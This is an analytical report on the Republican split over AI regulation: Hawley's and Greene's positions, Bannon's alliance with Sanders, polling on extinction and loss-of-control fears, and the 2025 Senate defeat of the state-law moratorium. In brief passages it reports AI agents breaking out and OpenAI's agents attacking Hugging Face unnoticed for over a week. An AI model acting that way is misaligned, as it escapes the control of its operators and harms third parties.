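Hawley, too, has made the issue a question about the party. In June 2026 he spoke to about 500 people at a black-tie gala of American Compass, a populist think tank close to Vance and to Secretary of State Marco Rubio (American Compass, 2026). He told them that Republicans could be "the party of the boardroom", which judges a policy by what it does to a stock, or the party of the worker, the family and the small town (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, 2026). Hawley was telling an audience with ties to Vance, who claims to belong to both the populist and the technology camps, that the party would have to choose between them.

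### Creatures and gods

Hawley opened the 2025 speech with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who tries to escape death. Gilgamesh finds a plant that restores youth, but a serpent eats it and he goes home still mortal. Hawley drew the moral that people are "creatures—not gods", and that their frailty is part of their dignity. On this view, technologists who hope to live forever as software are repeating an ancient sin.

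He also drew a political conclusion from the belief in a single God, saying that "we allow no man or class of men to rule over us". For him, the religious argument and the argument about power are the same, because people who try to become gods will end up ruling over those who remain human.

Others at the conference were fiercer. Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, called AI developers "betrayers of our species, traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He then confronted Palantir's chief technology officer from the audience, telling him that the AI industry had almost nothing in common with national conservatism. Many religious Christians regard AI as a kind of "false god", according to Fortune (2026), and so treat relying on it as idolatry.

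Anyone who thinks it is wrong to build a godlike machine, or to consult one, would have no reason to relax if researchers found a reliable way to keep a superintelligent system obedient. They might be more alarmed by a machine that works perfectly. The same discovery should reassure people who fear loss of control. The two groups can support the same restrictions for now, but they would disagree about them if the companies solved the technical problem.

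### Greene and the states

Greene came to the issue after voting in May 2025 for Trump's "big, beautiful bill", a budget package that passed the House by one vote. On June 3 she wrote on X that she had not known it would bar states from regulating AI for ten years. She said she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to the provision, called it a violation of states' rights and said she would have voted no had she known, the Washington Examiner reported.

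Two days later Greene chaired a House hearing on AI. She called the moratorium "a pause for 10 years in federalism" and said she had thought she was voting on taxes, energy and border security, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. She promised to vote against the whole package if the Senate sent the provision back unchanged (FOX 13 News, *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill*). Speaker Johnson considered the moratorium vital to national security and suggested that it would stay (Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

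States' rights is an argument about who should regulate, not really about AI. It would apply equally to a federal ban on state fishing laws, and a state that kept its power to regulate AI could choose not to use it. Greene told the hearing that she supported AI in many uses. She objected to Congress taking a decision away from Georgia.

But her second reason did concern AI. She wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, and that giving it free rein while tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous. This is a sensible argument for keeping the power to respond to dangers nobody can forecast. Those dangers include loss of control, but they could just as well be fraud or mass unemployment. When the Senate removed the moratorium, Greene wrote, "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now" (The Markup, 2025). The second half is the closest she came to talking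 about catastrophe, and it reads at least partly as a joke. She made all these remarks about a year before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of what she thinks about loss of control now.

Hawley also defends the states' freedom to regulate AI, but mainly as a stopgap. In his conference speech he accused conservatives who supported the moratorium of being out to destroy the federalism they claimed to cherish. He wanted the states free to act "while Congress gets its act together", however, and most of what he proposed in the speech was national regulation. Greene treated leaving the matter to the states as a principle, so she might object even to a federal law strict enough to satisfy Hawley.

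### Who says that AI could escape human control?

Hawley put loss of control into a bill less than four weeks after the speech. His AI Risk Evaluation Act would have the Energy Department collect data on "adverse AI incidents". According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), these include loss-of-control scenarios, threats to critical infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. Most of the other items repeated his older concerns. The bill would also make developers submit their most advanced systems for approval before deployment.

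His speeches and articles since then warn about people gaining power through AI, though his wording can suggest a machine making its own decisions. At the June 2026 gala he said that AI, "left to itself", would not choose moral liberty, but he went on to say that it would "gather power into the fewest hands the world has ever seen".

A few days later Hawley (2026), in *Hawley Op-Ed*, argued that AI will control us if we do not control it. He organized the article around jobs, data centers and safety, and began in Festus, Missouri, where hundreds of residents had packed a high school gymnasium over a planned $6 billion data center. According to Morning Answer Chicago's *Senator Hawley’s AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, the council approved the project, and voters then voted out every incumbent who had supported it. Hawley also described a suicidal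 sixteen-year-old's conversations with a chatbot. Both stories are serious, but neither is about losing control of AI.

Hawley came much closer in September 2026, in a letter to Altman about the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI". He added that three Anthropic researchers had just put the chance of AI killing all human beings within a decade at more than 10%, as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Both times he was reporting what researchers had said, and he gave no estimate of his own.

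Hawley has no technical training, so he is right to defer to the people who build these systems. But he then depends on witnesses from an industry he has told voters not to trust, and a Republican who thinks Anthropic's warnings are a sales pitch will not be persuaded by hearing them from him.

Bannon started earlier. On a *War Room* episode in the spring or early summer of 2025, he called the leaders of the AI industry "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", naming Amodei, Musk and Altman, and said they were talking about a "Big Bang" for AI. Salon (2025) connects such talk to the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI can improve itself and sets off a cascade of advances that nobody can control. That idea is close to careful definitions of loss of control, but Bannon mixes it with the Book of Revelation, so it is hard to tell how much of it he means as a forecast.

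Bannon's signature on the Statement on Superintelligence is clearer evidence that he fears losing control of AI as well as losing jobs to it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about catastrophic AI risk for years, published the statement in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. Glenn Beck, a broadcaster with a large conservative audience, also signed, as did some of the scientists who founded modern AI. The statement lists worries ranging from people losing their economic usefulness to human extinction, so a signature doesn't show which of them persuaded the signer. But the ban would apply only to systems that might be beyond control, not to today's job-replacing software, so someone worried only about jobs would have little reason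 to ask for it.

In March 2026 Bannon joined progressives, labor unions and faith groups in a broader declaration of more than thirty principles. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists its five themes, among them keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power and corporate accountability. The declaration covers the concerns of nearly every critic of AI, so it reveals less about the views of any one of them. In May Bannon was one of more than sixty Trump loyalists who wrote to the president asking him to test and approve powerful AI models before their release, according to Fortune. Such testing addresses dangerous systems, whether the danger comes from the people who use them or from the systems themselves, but it would do little for workers whose jobs a perfectly safe model can do.

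Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent, made the most explicit claim from Bannon's circle when he said in Dallas that AI agents had already broken out. He was referring to a real event, whereas Hawley had none to cite in 2025, though OpenAI had regained control of its agents by the time Allen spoke. Allen now works as an organizer for Humans First, which opposes the AI industry. Spitfire News describes him at one of the group's events as a Trump voter in a mostly liberal audience, listening to three organizers with backgrounds on the left.

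### Bannon's alliance with Sanders

On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, organized by the Future of Life Institute. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) says the program also included religious leaders, Hollywood actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

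Sanders argued that if AI surpasses human intelligence it "will escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences". *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Bannon, who spoke after him, praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk". Bannon also spoke of a "bottomless pit abyss of the downside", but his specific objection was about money. He said the companies wanted "to socialize all the risk with the American people", including through bailouts, and to keep the profits.

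Sanders wants a stricter ban on superintelligence than the one in the statement Bannon signed in 2025, which could end once the statement's two conditions were met. Earlier that month Sanders had announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had written safety rules. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

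They also disagree about who should act. Bannon said that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", so he wanted Trump to use his executive powers. He was right that it would be slow, since Congress was about to leave for the election campaign. But an executive order lasts only as long as a president wants it to. The day before Bannon's remarks, Trump had called the fear of superintelligence a hoax, so he was unlikely to act urgently, though the June order on reviewing powerful models suggests that Bannon's request wasn't hopeless.

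Bannon's loyalty to Trump limits how hard he can push. Sanders told the same audience that the president's ignorance about AI was "truly embarrassing". Bannon said only that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion of the president" and that people had to rise above partisanship.

Bannon has more allies inside the party than his pairing with Sanders suggests. In January 2026 a White House reporter, Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, told him on *War Room* that four coalitions were competing for Trump's attention on AI, and that three of them were united against the fourth, the accelerationists led by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). However, it is easier for the three to oppose Andreessen than to agree on a law. A group that wants to keep chatbots away from children, for example, can do that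 without a ban on superintelligence.

### Is it only hostility to technology companies?

Accelerationists can object that the dissenters already disliked large technology companies and are using AI as a new reason to attack them. Hawley's record fits this objection well. He published a book called *The Tyranny of Big Tech* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In the conference speech he called for repealing Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post, and for age checks and property rights in personal data. None of these proposals depends on the existence of language models, and none would stop an AI system from escaping. Bannon knows that the issue is politically useful. On Washington Week with The Atlantic, a journalist who had interviewed him at length said Bannon agreed with Sanders that AI is "100 percent populist fodder because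 people are so angry".

The American Conservative made a related criticism from the right in an article published after the 2025 conference. It argued that conservatives have struggled to find an enemy to replace communism and that Hawley wanted transhumanism to fill the role, although it is "a fringe notion". Most people who work on AI probably don't plan to upload their minds to live forever. Hawley had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that AI was serving transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". That makes his claim almost impossible to test, because nothing an engineer says about her own motives could count against it. He would lose little by dropping the claim, because his predictions about jobs and the concentration of power don't depend on whether anyone in Silicon Valley wants to live forever.

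The free-market analyst Jessica Melugin makes a friendlier version of the objection. According to Morning Answer Chicago's summary of her reply to Hawley's June article, she accepts that his concerns are legitimate but rejects his conclusion that the government should take the lead. Republicans who share her view can worry about children and electricity bills without supporting a new federal power to approve AI models.

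The dissenters reply that the companies have earned the hostility. Hawley pointed to Meta's internal documents, which permitted its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. He argued that the same firms had promised benefits from social media but delivered addiction and surveillance. Hawley's suspicion of these companies is old, but their past conduct is a fair reason to doubt their promises about a more powerful product.

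Suspicion of the companies can also support a fear of losing control of AI, because developers currently are usually the ones who test, isolate and monitor their own systems. Bannon has insulted executives as competent only in a narrow area of technology. If he is right, the people able to build a very powerful system are unable to manage it, which is dangerous. People who already distrusted OpenAI's supervision of its models were better prepared for the news that, in July 2026, the company took more than a week to learn that its own agents were attacking another company.

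But distrust of AI companies can just as easily lead people to doubt the danger. Republicans interviewed for Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) intensely distrusted the largest AI companies, and for that reason dismissed their apocalyptic warnings as a money grab. So dislike of technology companies can't be the whole reason people fear catastrophe, since these Republicans don't fear it. Their reaction is also a problem for Hawley and Bannon, who have spent years telling conservatives not to believe these companies and now need them to believe the most alarming claim from people in the industry.

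## How worried are Republican voters, and about what?

About half of Republicans say AI makes them more concerned than excited, and nearly half are at least somewhat concerned that it could end the human race. Most want the government to test powerful models. But very few voters name AI among the country's biggest problems, and Republicans' answers about bans and preemption depend heavily on the wording of the question.

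Pollsters collected all these answers before Trump called the fear of superintelligence a hoax in September 2026, and most of them before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The pollsters also define Republicans differently. Some include independents who lean toward the party, some count only self-described Republicans, and some report on 2024 Trump voters.

### General concern

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that half of Republicans were more concerned than excited, as were 51% of Democrats. The Republican figure had fallen nine points since 2023, while the Democratic one had risen five. When Pew asked again in June 2026, 52% of all adults were more concerned than excited, about the same as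 a year earlier, according to the survey firm SSRS (2026).

Pew's question makes people weigh concern about AI against excitement about it. An independent Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked about each feeling separately in telephone interviews with 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23, 2026. It found that 78% of Republicans were concerned and 38% were excited. Those figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of Republicans were both. Most of the concern was mild, with only 28% of Republicans "very" concerned, compared with 49% of Democrats.

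Republicans seem to have become more comfortable with the people in charge of AI. The share with little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly fell from 60% in 2024 to 53% in February 2026, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The share who doubted the government's ability to regulate it fell from 70% to 61%, while among Democrats it rose from 54% to 74%. The two parties moved in opposite directions after Trump replaced Biden, so some people were probably judging the president more than the technology. In a survey reported by The Washington Times (2026) in May 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. People often misjudge how their own opinions have changed, but that result fits Pew's trend.

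Republicans worry more about job losses in general than about losing their own jobs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 61% of Republicans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 26% of those with a job were concerned that it would make their own obsolete. Republicans also worry about misuse. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 750 Republican voters from May 8 to 10, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 83% were concerned that foreign adversaries, terrorists or criminals could exploit advanced AI to harm Americans.

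Voters mention such dangers less often when nobody suggests them. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, people described AI in their own words. Only 10% of all voters called it frightening or dangerous, down from 16% in 2023. Another 5% brought up jobs, and 1% mentioned fears out of science fiction.

### Extinction and loss of control

The clearest independent measure of Republicans' fear of extinction comes from YouGov (2026), which surveyed 1,099 adult citizens online from March 31 to April 2. It asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Among the 309 Republicans, 48% were concerned (18% very and 30% somewhat), 35% were not very or not at all concerned, and 17% weren't sure. The figures for Trump voters were almost identical, and Democrats were only a little more worried, with 52% concerned.

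People can be concerned about extinction without expecting it. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably be very concerned. The question also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so it covers both a terrorist who uses AI to engineer a virus and an AI system that nobody can switch off.

In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Since AI is a technology, this figure should logically have been at least as high as the one for AI. Naming a specific danger makes it easier to picture, which alone may raise the number.

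The highest figures come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters, 339 of them Republicans, on June 10 and 11, 2026. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 82% of Republicans agreed and 6% disagreed with a statement that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it.

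That is the most direct question about loss of control that any of these pollsters asked Republicans, but it is a poor one. It combines two claims, so someone who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to keep an eye on it can't answer accurately. It also offers no opposing argument, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, particularly on subjects they haven't thought much about. The same problem affects AIPI's finding that 83% of Republicans want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, since few people would object to an off switch on anything.

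The gap between 48% and 82% is therefore weak evidence of how many Republicans fear loss of control. It probably arises because a large majority accept the idea when they hear it stated, while fewer than half report fearing the worst outcome.

People may worry more about losing control to AI slowly and passively than about extinction. YouGov also found that 57% of all adult citizens were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making, while 45% were very concerned about AI replacing jobs and 18% about the end of the human race.

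### How precise are these numbers?

A poll of a thousand people includes only three or four hundred Republicans, so its Republican results are less certain than its results for the full sample. The standard margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people interviewed. If half of 400 randomly chosen Republicans say they are worried, the margin is 4.9 percentage points, meaning that about 95% of such surveys would give a result within 4.9 points of the true figure.

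The real margin of error is usually wider because pollsters weight their data. If a sample has too few young men, pollsters count each young man's answers for more, so a few unusual people can move the result. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago, interviewed 412 Republicans and Republican-leaning independents in May. The simple formula gives a margin of 4.8 points, but AP-NORC published 5.9. Its 412 interviews were about as informative as 276 from a perfectly random sample.

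YouGov asked only 309 Republicans its extinction question. The margin of error from sample size alone is 5.6 points, and if weighting widens it as much as it does for YouGov's full sample, the true margin is about 7. The share of Republicans concerned about extinction could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 55%. That range is too wide to tell whether a majority of Republicans are concerned, or whether they worry less than Democrats. The 11-point gap between "AI" and "a technology" is only just bigger than chance would explain, assuming the other survey had a similar number of Republicans.

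Margins of error also cover only the chance variation in who gets sampled. Pew and Quinnipiac choose people at random, but YouGov draws on an online panel of volunteers. If those volunteers are unusually comfortable with computers, or unusually anxious about them, the margin of error won't reflect that.

### Testing and regulation

The most reliable finding in this polling is that few Republicans want no rules at all. Four organizations worded their questions differently and got similar results. In ARI's poll, 12% chose releasing AI systems without any testing standards, even voluntary ones. In AIPI's poll, 9% preferred no regulation to mandatory guardrails. Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May 2026 that 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania asked about government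 regulation of AI in June and July, 9% of Republicans said there was too much.

It is harder to say how many Republicans want more regulation. YouGov found that 77% wanted AI to be more regulated, but only 59% in the Quinnipiac poll said that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 58% in Annenberg's said it was doing too little. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, also got 59% when it asked about more regulation to limit AI's negative effects. Party loyalty may explain some of the gap. Republicans can say that AI needs more rules without criticizing a Republican administration, but that is harder when they are asked whether the government has done enough. Annenberg's figure was up from 53% in February and March, but each survey included only about 500 Republicans, so the five-point rise could be chance.

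Majorities of Republicans supported mandatory testing in all three poll questions. When ARI asked them to choose among three approaches, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing of the most advanced systems, and 17% wanted companies to test voluntarily. In a similar AIPI question, 62% preferred required government review and 24% preferred voluntary review. AIPI also asked about a bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release. Republicans supported it 72% to 14%, even though the question included the objection that it would slow innovation and give the government too much control.

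The question about the bill mentioned "bad actors", and others in AIPI's survey mentioned cyberattacks and bioweapons, so some people who support testing may be thinking of misuse rather than loss of control. The distinction matters less for testing than for other policies, because a government able to test models for one danger could also test them for the other.

Support for testing also depends partly on whose idea it appears to be. When AIPI described tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats supported them. When it asked whether review should be mandatory, without presenting it as something the administration was doing, 62% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats were in favor.

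ARI used Trump's name more directly, telling Republicans that he was considering a plan to test advanced AI for national security risks. 77% supported the plan. ARI also told them he had called for safeguards against "uncontrolled AI agents", and 89% agreed with him. The second question comes close to asking about loss of control, but agreeing with it also meant agreeing with Trump.

ARI also asked voters to choose between remarks by two officials. Sacks had said, "We've got to let the private sector cook", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had promised to make sure that "things stay safe". Republicans preferred Bessent's view by 71% to 12%. This was not a very fair comparison, because Sacks has better arguments than the slang remark ARI quoted. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, tested a longer quotation from Sacks about cutting red tape so that American companies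 could win, without naming him. Among all voters, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed.

### What happens when safety has a price?

In 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Among Republicans, 79% said yes. However, slower development is a vague drawback, and many people might consider it a benefit.

Politico named a more specific downside when it asked Trump voters whether to put safety first "even if that means China develops faster". Self-described MAGA supporters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to develop AI as fast as possible to beat China. Among other Trump voters, 54% chose safety, which is still 25 points below Gallup's figure for Republicans. The two questions differ in other ways, but the prospect of losing to China almost certainly explains part of the gap. Sacks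 and Vance rely on the China argument more than any other, and it seems to persuade some Republican voters, though not enough to give them a majority.

Mentioning China affects answers less when a question presents beating it only as a reason for speed. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful AI development to rapid advances meant to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Republicans were more willing than Democrats to move quickly, but most still chose caution.

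Republicans' view of international agreements depends even more on the details. AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the objection that China might continue without restrictions. Republicans were in favor by only 49% to 33%. A month earlier, ARI had presented an agreement as a victory for Trump. It asked whether Republicans would support him negotiating a deal in which he would "force" China to accept American rules on AI, and 77% said they would.

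### Would Republicans support a ban?

In the most useful test of wording, AIPI described three policies and asked voters to choose between two at a time. Under "no regulation", only users would be responsible for illegal activity involving AI. Under "guardrails", companies would have to take safety measures, including some to stop AI from evading human control. Under the "ban", building any system more powerful than today's would be illegal until research showed it would be safe.

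Republicans preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 56% to 24%, but they preferred guardrails to the ban by 69% to 18%. An activist could therefore report that a majority of Republicans want the ban, and an industry lobbyist could cite the same survey to report that fewer than one in five do. The results are consistent because Republicans who fear AI mostly prefer a ban to no regulation but would much rather have something in between.

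The ban AIPI described is in one way broader than the ban on superintelligence that Bannon endorsed, because it would stop every system more powerful than current ones, even those far short of superintelligence. AIPI also asked whether companies should hold off building AI "smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control over it, which is closer to Bannon's position. Republicans agreed by 83% to 8%. This statement was also one-sided, and it sounds less like a ban than a condition any responsible company would meet. Politicians who want a ban might sell it to Republicans by framing it this way.

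### Preemption

Polls on preemption seem to contradict one another. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that Trump voters opposed the moratorium by more than 20 points. YouGov surveyed 763 people who had voted in 2024 on the institute's behalf on June 18, 2025, while Congress was debating the measure. The institute's *Poll*, from November 2025, found Trump voters still opposed when Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to a military spending bill. But in YouGov's own survey the following spring, Republicans favored letting the federal government block state AI laws.

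In its February and March 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked instead which level of government should take the lead.

| What the pollster asked about | Poll and group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congress blocking state regulation for ten years | Institute for Family Studies, June 2025, Trump voters | Opposed by more than 20 points |
| Congress adding a block on state regulation to a military spending bill | Institute for Family Studies, November 2025, Trump voters | 25% support, 43% oppose, 32% unsure |
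| The federal government blocking state AI laws | YouGov, March–April 2026, Republicans | 43% support, 28% oppose, 28% unsure |
| Who should take the lead on regulating AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, Republicans | 48% federal government, 15% states, 37% unsure |
| Who should set the rules | Politico, May 2026, Trump voters | 59% federal government, 24% states |
| Whether states may regulate AI | AIPI, June 2026, Republicans | 20% yes, 47% until Congress passes a law, 20% no, 13% unsure |

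The swing from 18 points against preemption to 15 points in favor is too large to be sampling error, and the wording probably explains much of it. A ten-year ban sounds extreme, and putting an AI rule into a military spending bill sounds like a trick. YouGov's spring question mentioned neither, and in 2026 "the federal government" meant Trump's government. Some Republicans may also have changed their minds to agree with Trump, who signed his executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, between the two surveys.

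Many had no firm opinion to change. In the YouGov and Annenberg polls and the institute's November poll, between 28% and 37% were unsure about preemption, far more than were unsure about testing. Only 13% were unsure in AIPI's poll, which offered a middle option. Preemption is a technical question about federalism, and most people don't think about it much.

The AIPI result suggests a position consistent with most of the other results. Two thirds of Republicans would let states regulate AI at least until Congress acts, and most Trump voters want the federal government to write the rules eventually. This is close to Hawley's view that states should be free to act in the meantime. It gives little support to a moratorium that blocks state laws without replacing them, or to Greene's view that regulation should be left to the states permanently.

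### MAGA supporters, age and education

Politico's poll is the best evidence on whether MAGA supporters differ from other Trump voters, and it shows that they are more relaxed about AI. Among MAGA supporters, 42% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 51% of other Trump voters, and 55% said the administration had done enough to keep America ahead in AI, compared with 43% of the others. Together with the split over China, this counts against the dissenters' claim to speak for the base. Bannon's *War Room* audience may be more hostile to AI than other Republicans, but MAGA supporters in general are closer to the administration's position than other Trump voters are.

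MAGA supporters don't necessarily agree with the administration's repeated message that the AI race with China comes before safety. Among those who chose a side, half chose safety.

Pollsters usually publish results by age and education for all adults, not for Republicans alone. In AIPI's survey, 49% of voters aged 65 and over were "mostly concerned" about AI, compared with 27% of those under 35, and older voters were also more supportive of safety reviews. In the Fox News poll, however, voters under 30 were more likely than older ones to want a slower pace. In the institute's June 2025 survey, people aged 18 to 34 opposed the moratorium by more than seven to one, a wider margin than any other age group. Age has no simple effect, perhaps because older people distrust the technology itself while younger people have more years of work left for it to disrupt.

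Education makes a small difference to how much people fear AI and a larger one to which policies they support. In YouGov's poll, 20% of people without a college degree were very concerned about human extinction, compared with 14% of graduates. When AIPI asked voters to choose between a ban and guardrails, 25% of those without a degree chose the ban, almost twice the share of graduates. Republicans have become the party of voters without degrees, so the dissenters may find more support for drastic measures among these voters than among professional conservatives.

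YouGov, AIPI and Quinnipiac do not break down their detailed results by religion. That is a serious gap, because much of the argument on the right is about whether AI is a false god. In its January 2026 survey, the Institute for Family Studies tested a quotation from Pope Leo XIV without naming him, and 60% of all voters agreed that people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment. But people who are not religious could also agree with that.

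### Can polls by advocacy groups be trusted?

AIPI, ARI and the Institute for Family Studies all want more regulation, or at least fewer limits on state regulation, but their samples aren't necessarily bad. In AIPI's survey, 52% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, almost the same share as in Pew's much larger random sample.

A sponsor has more influence over which questions the pollster asks and how. When a poll presents a statement without a counterargument, as AIPI's did on loss of control, the result is best treated as an upper limit on support. It shows that a politician could defend the position without shocking Republican voters, but not how many of them would still agree after a month of advertisements against it. AIPI's questions with arguments on both sides are better, and AIPI published the result in which its respondents rejected a ban.

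Independent pollsters word their questions more neutrally and repeat them for years, so their polls are the better guide to trends. But they have mostly asked about daily life, jobs and trust. Apart from YouGov's question on extinction, most of the evidence on how Republicans view the risk of losing control of AI comes from groups that hoped to find them worried.

A sponsor can also choose which results to emphasize. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), the Institute for Family Studies surveyed almost 6,200 people, with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. In an experiment within the survey, each respondent heard that a local candidate of one party had taken one position on AI, then said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. The researchers assigned the party and position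 at random, so differences between the groups show the effect of the position itself.

Republican voters rewarded candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. They were roughly neutral on preemption nationally, but they punished Republican candidates who supported it in the states that Trump won by the widest margins and favored such candidates in Democratic states. The Institute for Family Studies' summary of its results, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, calls support for accelerationism a political loser for Republicans, especially in red states. The red-state result is real and worrying for any Republican who could face a primary there, but the summary leaves out the neutral national result and the favorable one in Democratic states.

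None of the positions in the experiment concerned loss of control, but the survey separately asked when AI companies should face major fines. Among all voters, 69% wanted fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and almost the same share wanted them if a chatbot gave instructions to a terrorist or talked a depressed teenager into suicide. Voters apparently see a rogue system as one more kind of harm that companies should pay for, rather than as a separate class of danger.

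### Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

The dissenters' claim to a popular cause is weak because few voters consider AI one of the country's biggest issues. In an April 2026 poll for Puck (2026), a political news site, 3% of voters picked AI when asked to choose the top two issues from a list. By July the figure was 4%, compared with 45% for the cost of living, 30% for political corruption and 18% for immigration.

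Those figures are for all voters, but they limit how many Republicans could have picked AI. About a third of voters are Republicans, so even if every voter who picked AI in July had been a Republican, they would have made up only about one Republican in eight. The true share is probably much closer to 4%.

People can apparently believe that AI might kill everyone and still not treat it as a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *NEW POLL*). 25% of voters thought extinction was possible but didn't rank AI that high.

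Some of these voters may think extinction is far away, or that politicians can't prevent it. Others may have given a casual answer to a strange question. Most people pay for groceries every week but haven't yet seen AI do them any harm. AI could also affect how people vote through concern about electricity prices or jobs, even if they never choose "artificial intelligence" from a list of issues, since many would call those problems the cost of living or the economy.

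In AIPI's June survey, 69% of Republicans thought AI would become more important in politics, and 19% thought it would become less important. Neither party had yet won voters' confidence on the issue. Navigator found that 25% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 23% trusted Democrats more, while most of the rest trusted neither party or didn't know.

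## Which side has prevailed in Congress and the states?

The dissenters have been much better at stopping bills than at passing them. In 2025 they twice helped keep Congress from overriding state AI laws. But neither chamber has passed a federal rule about loss of control, and in Utah, where the Republican governor is wary of AI, a bill on catastrophic risk failed after the White House objected.

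### The ten-year moratorium

Trump's budget package reached the Senate in 2025 with a clause barring states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Greene said she hadn't known about the clause when she voted for the package in the House. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the moratorium.

Cruz wanted to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company that trains one model for the whole country can't easily make a version for each state, so the strictest state may set the rule for everyone. That is a reason to have a single national standard, but the moratorium didn't contain one. Amodei, who wanted Congress to make developers disclose how they test their models, called the ten-year ban "too blunt".

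Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to spending and revenue, so Cruz made the ban on state AI laws a condition for receiving federal grants for broadband and AI. This backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Only $500 million was for AI deployment, but opponents warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the whole $42 billion broadband program. This gave senators from rural states a reason to object even if they had no opinion about AI.

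Republicans in state government objected too. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove the clause. In Cruz's state, Republican state senator Angela Paxton called it "federal overreach". She said the clause would stop Texas from enforcing new laws against AI-generated child pornography, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

The loudest Republican opponent in the Senate was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On Sunday, June 29, she agreed with Cruz on a weaker version. It would have lasted five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have had to prove that even the exempt laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to Axios (2025). Any law that makes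 a chatbot safer for children puts some burden on the chatbot, so a company could have challenged nearly all the exempt laws. Advocacy groups told Blackburn that Tennessee would lose the protections she was trying to save.

Blackburn dropped the deal on Monday night. She joined Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in sponsoring an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on July 1 (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

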